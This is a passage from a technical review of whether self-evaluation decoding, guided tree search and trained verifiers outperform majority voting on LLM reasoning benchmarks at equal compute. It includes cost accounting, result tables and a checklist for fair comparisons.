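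The cache is less useful for verdicts, because the stored results for each token depend on all the text before it. Luo and colleagues' verdict prompt begins with an instruction, so the model has to read the answer again from the start. Putting the verdict request after the answer in the original conversation would avoid most of this rereading. But the answer would then appear as the model's own reply, which inflated scores in the study of overconfidence. Anyone who does this would therefore need to retest how well the scores rank answers to the same question.

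Stopping early can save more tokens. If all five completions at the first branch point reach the same final answer, the decoder could accept it after 20 + 5 × 180 = 920 tokens, less than a quarter of the full token count. It could also stop when an answer's score passes a threshold, though how well this works depends on how well calibrated the scores are. A fair comparison would let the vote stop early too, for example when its first few samples agree.

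### Tokens, time and memory

Two methods that write the same number of tokens can differ greatly in speed. A vote can generate all its answers in parallel, but a branching decoder has to finish and score the completions at one branch point before it can move on to the next. For the example with reuse and caching, the comparison is:

| Measure | Self-Evaluation Decoding | Vote of 19 |
|---|---|---|
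| Tokens written | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Tokens read | 6,400 | 100 |
| Tokens written one after another | 920 | 200 |
| Answers in memory at once | 5 | 19 |

With enough hardware, the vote takes about as long as a single answer. The branching decoder takes at least 4.6 times as long, not counting the time the verdicts take. Chen, White and colleagues found that tree search was 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods such as re-ranking.

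The branching decoder needs less memory than the vote because it holds fewer answers at once. On a device that can fit only five answers, the vote would have to run in four batches and would lose most of its speed advantage. Using a separate evaluator changes the memory comparison, because its parameters also take up memory.

A model usually reads tokens faster than it writes them, because it can process a whole prompt in parallel but must write its output one token at a time. Counting only the written tokens leaves out the computation used for reading, but counting read and written tokens equally overstates the delay from reading.

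### Why published costs are hard to compare

Papers on search methods use different accounting rules. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey, point out that reported gains mix together the size of the writing model, the cost of evaluation, the cost of outside checks and assumptions about hardware. They propose reporting the computation for writing, evaluation and outside checks separately, along with the elapsed time. Their approximate total for one question is

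C ≈ 2 · P_w · T_w + 2 · P_e · T_e + C_v

P_w and P_e are the numbers of parameters in the writing model and the evaluator, T_w and T_e are the numbers of tokens each processes, and C_v is the compute used by outside checks, such as running a program. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

Under this formula, a large evaluator can account for most of the computation. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes the 4,700 tokens from the first example and a 70-billion-parameter model reads the 7,500 tokens of completed answers. Writing takes about 66 trillion operations and evaluation about 1,050 trillion. With the same computation, the larger model could write about 40 answers. This is a serious objection to using a much larger model as the evaluator, as Luo and colleagues did in one experiment, unless the aim is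 only to study the effect of better scores.

Wei and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that evaluation should take 20% to 30% of the compute. In the example where a model evaluates its own answers, the reading needed for its verdicts takes 61%. The survey recommends re-ranking or a small majority vote instead of search when evaluation takes up most of the budget, the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness, or the questions are short or easy. It reports that search often improves on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% on tasks with reliable checks, but can require more than ten times the resources. A gain over greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that the search itself was worthwhile.

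Tokens per solved question, one of the measures the survey suggests, almost always favours the method that uses the fewest tokens, because accuracy rarely rises in proportion to token use. A curve of accuracy against tokens used is more useful, since it shows the best method for each token budget.

### Guided beam search against a vote

Xie and colleagues published enough token counts to make such a comparison for their search over reasoning steps. With Codex writing programs for GSM8K, the results were:

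| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 72.0% | 300 |
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 7,400 |
| Guided search, one program | 80.2% | 27,700 |
| Guided search with a final vote | 85.5% | 550,000 |

The search for a single program used 3.7 times as many tokens as the vote and was no more accurate, so its 8.2-point gain over one program is not evidence that self-evaluation is a good use of tokens. The guided search with a final vote was 5.1 points more accurate than the ordinary vote, but used 74 times as many tokens. A vote's accuracy tends to level off as samples are added, so the ordinary vote might never have reached the guided search's 85.5%, but Xie and colleagues didn't test a vote that used as many tokens.

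The token counts are slightly uneven, because the count for the guided search includes the extra tokens that the evaluator reads, while the counts for the other methods include only the tokens they write. This is unlikely to explain the difference, since sampling up to 80 candidates for each part of a 300-token program would take more than 20,000 tokens even without the tokens the evaluator reads.

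On StrategyQA, a test of questions that require several facts, guided search raised Codex's accuracy from 73.2% to 77.2%. The search used 11,600 tokens per question, compared with 60 for a single answer. This test did not include a majority-vote baseline.

A narrower search did better. With Llama-2-13B, Xie and colleagues kept three or four partial solutions and sampled two next steps for each, which gives at most eight candidates at a time instead of 80. They compared this search, followed by a vote among its final solutions, with an ordinary majority vote at a similar cost:

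| Test | Vote | Tokens | Guided search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.2% | 5,900 | 74.6% | 5,000 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 66.2% | 2,700 | 67.7% | 2,500 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7% | 1,900 | 49.6% | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

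The guided search scored higher than the vote on all five mathematics tests and used fewer tokens, even counting those the evaluator read. Its 4.3-point lead on GSM8K is 2.2 standard errors if the two accuracies are independent. This is real evidence that a search using self-evaluation can beat a vote with the same number of tokens.

The Llama-2 experiments don't show how much the verdicts contributed, because they don't include the same search without the verdicts. In the Codex experiments, searching by step probability alone produced most of the gain. On the two commonsense tests, the guided search did slightly worse than the vote. Xie and colleagues attribute this to shorter chains of reasoning, which give step-by-step evaluation fewer chances to stop a mistake from spreading.

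### Seven methods against repeated sampling

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made equal-cost comparison the purpose of the experiment. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It tested seven methods:

- a single greedy answer with written reasoning
- Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan before the solution
- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times
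- Reflexion, in which the model reflects and tries again only if it judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always makes three more attempts
- Best-of-8, in which the model sees eight of its own answers in one prompt and picks one
- a debate in which three copies of the model revise their answers over two rounds and then vote

For the baseline, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from this pool to find the average accuracy and number of written tokens for votes among 1 to 16 answers. Plotting these averages gives a curve of accuracy against tokens. Each method's accuracy could then be compared with the curve at the same number of written tokens, including those in the method's critiques and discarded attempts.

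These are the differences from the vote, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for comparing several methods on the same model and test. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
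| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method was significantly better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was significantly worse. Under a stricter correction across all 36, only two of those ten differences remained significant: Best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500. The 95% confidence intervals generally extend 3 to 6 points either side of the estimate, so the study could miss small benefits. Still, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-8 did worse than the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

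The cleanest test holds the samples fixed. Mirzaei took the eight answers from Best-of-8 and compared the model's pick with the most common answer among the same eight:

| Model and test | Model picks | Counting | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
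| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Voting was clearly better for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Best-of-8 also requires more reading, since the prompt for the model's pick contains all eight solutions. With Best-of-8, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 with voting. When Mirzaei counted tokens read as well as tokens written, the disadvantage of Best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

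The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On GSM8K, the model's pick differed from the most common answer on 30 of the 150 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, the model's pick was right in only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases. On MATH-500, the figures were 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3%. The model's pick would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote.

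Mirzaei predicts that larger models will converge with the vote but not overtake it. The evidence is thin, because the 7B percentages come from only five decisive questions on GSM8K and six on MATH-500. The 7B result also depends on how the study treats unfinished solutions. It limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which cut some solutions off, and counted those as wrong. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method and every baseline sample gave a readable answer, Best-of-8 was 2.7 points better than the equal-cost vote instead of 2.4 points worse. Those questions are easier than average, so neither figure establishes which method is better.

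Evaluations of a branching decoder should report how often it branches. With Reflexion, the 1.5B model rated its first answer correct on every question, so it never reflected and produced only one answer. Its results look good because it used little compute. Similarly, a decoder with a high entropy threshold might never branch, in which case its results would be those of greedy decoding.

The study doesn't test branching at tokens or reasoning steps. Its evaluator picks from a list of complete answers instead of scoring each one separately. Separate scoring might work better because it would avoid errors caused by the order of the list. The smallest model chose the first answer about three-quarters of the time. The results also don't cover frontier models, trained evaluators or tasks without a single correct answer. On such tasks, an ordinary vote is often impossible, so self-evaluation has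 fewer competing methods.

### What trained verifiers add

A trained verifier can make both re-ranking and search more accurate than a vote. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, compared several methods using a trained Llama-3-8B model for GSM8K and a trained Mistral-7B model for MATH-500. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search also uses simulated completions to decide which branches to explore. The counts cover only written tokens:

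| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
| Majority vote of 10 | 75.3% | 830 | 34.0% | 2,440 |
| Re-ranking of 10 | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Vote of 10, weighted by score | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Best-first search with FETCH | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |
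| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with FETCH | 85.3% | 2,600 | 40.0% | 22,900 |

On GSM8K, re-ranking beat the majority vote by 6.6 points with the same number of generated tokens. Ordinary best-first search added only another 0.5 points and generated three times as many tokens. Most of the benefit came from having a good evaluator, and using it during the search added very little.

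Wang and colleagues' method, FETCH, reduces the computation search needs by merging steps that mean the same thing, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". It also makes the verifier's scores steadier by changing how verifiers are trained and averaging the scores of two of them. With FETCH, best-first search was 3.3 points more accurate than re-ranking on GSM8K and generated only 5% more tokens.

Part of that lead may come from the improved verifiers, which the re-ranking baseline didn't use. Merging alone gave 83.6% with 880 tokens. That is 1.7 points above re-ranking, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors.

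Counting the tokens that the verifiers read narrows the advantage further. On GSM8K, each verifier is as large as the writing model. If caching lets each verifier read every written token only once, re-ranking processes about 1,660 tokens and the search with two verifiers about 2,610. Re-ranking could therefore use 16 answers instead of 10 while processing about as many tokens as the search.

The unguided vote is also a useful reference for Luo and colleagues' decoder, Self-Evaluation Decoding. The vote gained 9.6 points over greedy decoding on GSM8K with about ten times the tokens. Self-Evaluation Decoding gained 4.9 points for Llama-2-7B on the same test and may have used around 20 times the tokens. The models and training differ, so this doesn't prove that a vote would have done better than Luo and colleagues' decoder.

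### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Use the same trained model and the same questions for every method. If training the evaluator also improved the model's answers, the baseline should get that benefit too.
2. Sample a pool of answers and plot the accuracy of a majority vote against its cost. Compare the branching decoder with the point on this curve that matches its measured cost.
3. Re-rank independent samples at the same total cost, with the same evaluator and verdict prompt. This shows whether branching adds anything to the scores.
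4. Run the search with random scores and with token or step probabilities alone, to measure what the verdicts contribute.
5. Count discarded completions and everything the evaluator reads. Report written and read tokens separately, along with the size of each model, the elapsed time, the peak memory and the hardware.
6. Report how often the decoder branched, how often the verdicts changed its choice and how often those changes were right.
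7. Choose the threshold, the number of candidates and the weight on the verdict before looking at the test questions. Give the baselines the same length limit and the same chance to stop early, and report how many answers each method left unfinished.
8. Compare the methods question by question, repeat the random ones with different seeds, and give confidence intervals that allow for the number of comparisons.
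9. If the evaluator is larger than the writing model, also test what the evaluator could achieve by answering the questions itself with the same compute.

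## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models

A decoder that beats a majority vote on grade-school arithmetic may not beat it on other kinds of tasks, on harder questions, on material unlike its evaluator's training data, or with a different model. The evidence on these changes is uneven, and much of it comes from studies that test the correctness scores without using them to steer decoding.

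### Other tasks

The clearest evidence on whether the gains carry over to other tasks comes from the equal-compute comparison by Xie and colleagues. The search over reasoning steps beat a vote on mathematics but trailed it by 0.4 points on both commonsense tests. These deficits are too small to show that the search reduces accuracy. But with about 2,300 StrategyQA questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 points, so a true gain on StrategyQA as large as the 4.3 points on GSM8K is unlikely.

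Xie and colleagues' explanation was the shorter chains of reasoning. They also grouped Codex's results by the number of steps in the solution:

| Test | Steps | Questions | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fewer than 7 | 437 | 85.8% | 91.3% | 5.5 | 39% |
| GSM8K | Middle group | 524 | 74.8% | 82.6% | 7.8 | 31% |
| GSM8K | 9 or more | 358 | 72.9% | 82.6% | 9.8 | 36% |
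| StrategyQA | Fewer than 4 | 637 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 0.3 | 2% |
| StrategyQA | Middle group | 1,301 | 78.6% | 79.1% | 0.5 | 2% |
| StrategyQA | 5 or more | 351 | 68.4% | 71.8% | 3.4 | 11% |

The larger gains on longer solutions are only weak evidence that the search works better on long chains. On GSM8K it removed about a third of the errors at every length, so the longer solutions may have gained more just because more of them were wrong. The difference between gains of 5.5 and 9.8 points is also only about 1.1 standard errors. The GSM8K accuracies with search average 85.5%, which matches the version that used 550,000 tokens per question, so these gains were not measured at equal compute.

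Solution length can't explain all of the difference between the two tests either. The search removed 39% of the errors in GSM8K solutions with fewer than seven steps, but only 11% of those in StrategyQA solutions with five or more.

How easy a step is to check probably matters more. An evaluator can redo "8 × $5 = $40", but it needs the right facts and the right reading of the question to judge whether Freya combines two Greek goddesses. Xie and colleagues found that correctness scores differed substantially between right and wrong arithmetic solutions, but hardly at all between right and wrong commonsense ones. Most of the low-scoring StrategyQA answers were right.

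Some of the contrast may come from the format, because the model wrote programs for arithmetic and prose for commonsense questions. Format seems to matter on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, where the search raised Codex's accuracy by 8.2 points when the model wrote programs, but still by 6.3 points, from 65.6% to 71.9%, when it wrote prose.

A search also can't raise accuracy unless the model makes errors and its candidates differ. There were few errors and little variety among candidates on the counting test, where Codex was already nearly perfect. The same was true of a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible, where the search changed accuracy from 98.5% to 98.4%.

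*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) also found that gains depended on the task when a separately trained model chose among complete answers. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, where anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, this selector cut the error rate from 24.7% with a majority vote to 3.1%. On questions where most of the samples were already right, the selector added nothing, and on GSM8K it did slightly worse than the vote.

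### Adjusting the method to each task

Using a decoder on a new task also means choosing its settings again. Luo and colleagues tried ten values of α, the weight on the self-evaluation score, using 30 questions from each dataset. The best value was 0.8 for GSM8K and XieZhi, and 0.6 for HotpotQA. They take this as a sign that the model's ability to evaluate answers varies between datasets.

That conclusion is shaky, because one question out of 30 changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. At HotpotQA's accuracy of about 80%, the standard error on 30 questions is 7 points, so chance could easily decide which of ten values comes out best. The choice between 0.6 and 0.8 also makes little difference to decoding. When two leading tokens differ in probability by 0.11, the less probable one must have a self-evaluation score 0.07 higher to overtake the other at a weight of 0.6, and 0.03 higher at a weight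 of 0.8.

Xie and colleagues used equal weights for every task and found that the scores separated right from wrong answers about equally well over a range of weights. But the judged examples in their evaluation prompt are based on outputs from each task's training data, so a user with a new task would have to write new examples.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Tasks without a single right answer rule out an ordinary vote and make the uncertainty measures harder to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. A model that gave all 74 such numbers equal probability would have an entropy of 4.3, far above any threshold discussed so far. Yet every branch would be right, so a decoder would use all its compute choosing among equally good answers.

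Code is the best-studied task of this kind. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare their own complete solutions in pairs and rate both from 1 to 10. A solution's score is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference between the two ratings. If a solution beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or about 0.86.

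Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 verdicts. Singh and colleagues used 16 to 48. They first compared every solution with some others, then paired solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. This raised accuracy on programming and mathematics tests by up to 10% compared with rating each solution separately. It also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls, although a call that compares two solutions processes more text. The models included GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the tests included repairs to real software with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

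This is good evidence that self-evaluation can help choose among complete programs. It is weaker evidence for essays or advice, which don't simply pass or fail tests as programs do. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work found uncertainty estimates less reliable on questions with several valid answers.

### Harder questions

Majority voting works less well on harder questions, which should leave an evaluator more errors to correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a vote among 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most hard science problems. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among 64 answers would then be right only about 8% of the time.

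Users therefore need a way to tell in advance which questions to put to a vote. The study tested two signals that take little compute, agreement among a few samples and token entropy, and neither worked. This is a reason for caution about decoders that use entropy to allocate compute, though the study used it to choose between questions, not between positions in an answer.

The self-evaluation scores may also become less reliable as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. To vary difficulty without changing the task, they asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the true probabilities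 from US life tables.

For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest. Michael and colleagues point out that this pattern, long known in people, arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

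Such errors, like uniform inflation of a model's scores for its own answers, mainly affect a decoder that stops at a fixed score. It may stop too soon on hard questions and continue needlessly on easy ones. This part of the evidence is strong for the life-expectancy task, where the researchers controlled the difficulty exactly. But that task has no competing solutions to the same question, so it can't show whether the model also gets worse at ranking them.

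### Unfamiliar data

Luo and colleagues trained their evaluator on questions from the same three datasets they used to test the decoder, so their results don't show whether it would work on types of questions it wasn't trained on. The larger models they tried as evaluators did well on XieZhi, and the paper doesn't report training them this way. Such training may be necessary for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a strong general one.

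Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer directly, using a different score. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before it wrote anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. For each training question they sampled 30 answers and used the share of right ones as the target. They then measured how often a question the model could answer scored above one it could not, where chance is 50%:

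| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| GSM8K | 62.4% | 75.2% |

GSM8K was in neither training set, so the rise on it from 62.4% to 75.2% is evidence that more varied training helps with unfamiliar tasks. Transfer was also better in larger models. Calibration transferred poorly. After training on trivia alone, the model's estimates were mostly too low on other tasks, and after the varied training they were too high on GSM8K.

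Much of what the model learned was probably how hard questions are in general. The researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that were pretrained on different data. A's average predicted chance of success was 46% on trivia that only A could answer and 41% on trivia that only B could answer. The 5-point difference means that A's predictions depend only slightly on which questions A itself can answer.

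One of their experiments comes closer to what a decoder needs. They added part of a solution to each GSM8K question as a hint and checked how the prediction changed. It rose as the hint revealed more of a correct solution. It was lower for hints that led to a wrong answer, although these partly fooled the model. The question stayed the same, so general difficulty can't explain the difference. Differences in writing style might explain it, because the correct hints were reference solutions and the misleading ones came from the model.

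*CALIBER* is a more recent test of transfer, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model writes one confidence estimate before it reasons and another after it answers. Training rewards the first for matching the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and the second for matching whether this particular answer is right. For a confidence p and a target t, each reward is

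1 − (p − t)²

The results below are for the second estimate, before and after this training. Ranking is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where the two usually answer different questions.

| Test | 7B, calibration error | 7B, ranking | 30B, calibration error | 30B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 64.4% → 80.6% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 60.9% → 79.7% |
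| GPQA (science) | 0.419 → 0.093 | 58.4% → 58.5% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 62.6% → 73.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 76.3% → 80.9% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 59.7% → 85.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 → 0.296 | 59.2% → 66.9% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 58.3% → 67.3% |

Calibration improved on every test, but ranking did not always improve. On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three-quarters, while its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same. The training had taught it to be less confident in general, which helps someone reading the answer but doesn't help in choosing a branch. The larger model improved at ranking GPQA answers, in line with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models transfer better. Both models still answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

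The change between the two estimates is more informative about individual answers, because the first estimate depends only on the question. On the three unfamiliar tests, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong. Reasoning about a question therefore gave the model some information about whether its answer was right. But these average changes are small and come from different questions, so they don't show that the model could rank two answers to the same question.

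### Larger models and reasoning models

Most tests of these decoders used models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The gains differed even between models of similar size, such as Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on XieZhi.

Switching to a better model has often helped more than adding search to the old one. Xie and colleagues' search brought Codex to 80.2% on GSM8K, about the same as ChatGPT in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 92.0% without search. The researchers couldn't run their search on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide its token probabilities.

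A user can instead ask a commercial model to state its confidence, but models tend to give round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. Luo and colleagues' method chooses tokens based on small differences in score, and rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 would turn many of those differences into ties.

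Some evidence suggests that stronger models estimate their own correctness more accurately. In the life-expectancy test, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and 0.48 for six chat models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 four-option questions and measured the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

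Newer models were not always better, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Both studies compare confidence across different questions, so they don't test the choice between branches.

The training behind reasoning models can even damage their self-evaluation. *CALIBER* includes a comparison in which the same two models received ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers but not accurate confidence. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 76.1% to 78.9% for the smaller model and from 75.1% to 83.3% for the larger one, but the ranking score fell close to chance, from 64.4% to 50.2% and from 60.9% to 52.8% respectively. This fits the earlier result for GPT-OSS-120B, whose P(True) scores were no better than chance.

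### Will better models need these methods?

Better judgment makes self-evaluation more useful, but better answers leave it less to do. Both effects appear in the earlier formula, gain = c · (r − d), which multiplies the share of contested questions by the evaluator's lead over the default choice. With invented values for three models on the same test:

| Model | Contested questions | Evaluator right | Default right | Gain in points |
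|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 62% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Middling | 25% | 85% | 65% | 5.0 |
| Strong | 4% | 95% | 75% | 0.8 |

On this account, the gain is largest for a model that estimates correctness well but still makes many mistakes. A strong model could therefore gain more on a harder test, where it makes more mistakes, as long as its estimates stay accurate.

Reasoning models also check intermediate results and correct their own mistakes, so a poor token is less likely to make the final answer wrong. Self-verification training like that of Chen and colleagues strengthens this ability. An outside evaluator then helps only if it catches mistakes that the model's own checks miss.

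Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a better choice among a model's answers could improve on a majority vote. They tested three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B) on 150 recent competition problems. The majority vote among 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect evaluator could gain 9.3 percentage points by choosing among them. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right.

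Ma and Zhang then tested several sources of a second opinion. Each supplied eight more answers, which replaced the original vote only if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. Eight more answers from the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when k was 7 or 8. They usually confirmed the original vote when it was right and usually failed to agree on any answer when it was wrong. More reasoning by the same model thus gave little new information, although this comparison tested only new answers from the model, not its verdicts on the old ones.

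Programs did better. The model wrote eight programs, and switching to a different answer when at least five agreed on it corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7. Requiring at least six to agree corrected 2.6 and introduced none. Running code added new information, as it did with the database queries in the earlier tests of evaluators. Evidence for the strictest setting, which required all eight programs to agree, is limited because the answer changed on only eight distinct problems.

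Help from a more accurate model corrected more errors. But when either of the two stronger models was used to help the 8-billion-parameter one, the combination, which included 16 answers from the weaker model, was less accurate than a vote among the stronger model's eight answers alone. Using GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B together did not clearly improve on Qwen3-30B alone.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions about videos. A weak evaluator was much better at choosing among another model's answers than at answering by itself, but it did worse than a majority vote. A strong evaluator beat the vote but was hardly more accurate than when it answered by itself. On one test, an evaluator was more accurate answering the questions itself than choosing among the candidates.

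The study recommends a low-compute check on a small set of questions with known answers before devoting compute to selection. The user measures the accuracy of a vote among the candidates, then has the evaluator answer the same questions without seeing the candidates. If the evaluator's choices among the candidates are no more accurate than the vote, the better option is the vote or the evaluator's own answers, whichever is more accurate. When a model evaluates itself, its own answers are just more samples for the vote, so selecting by its verdicts has to beat a slightly larger vote.
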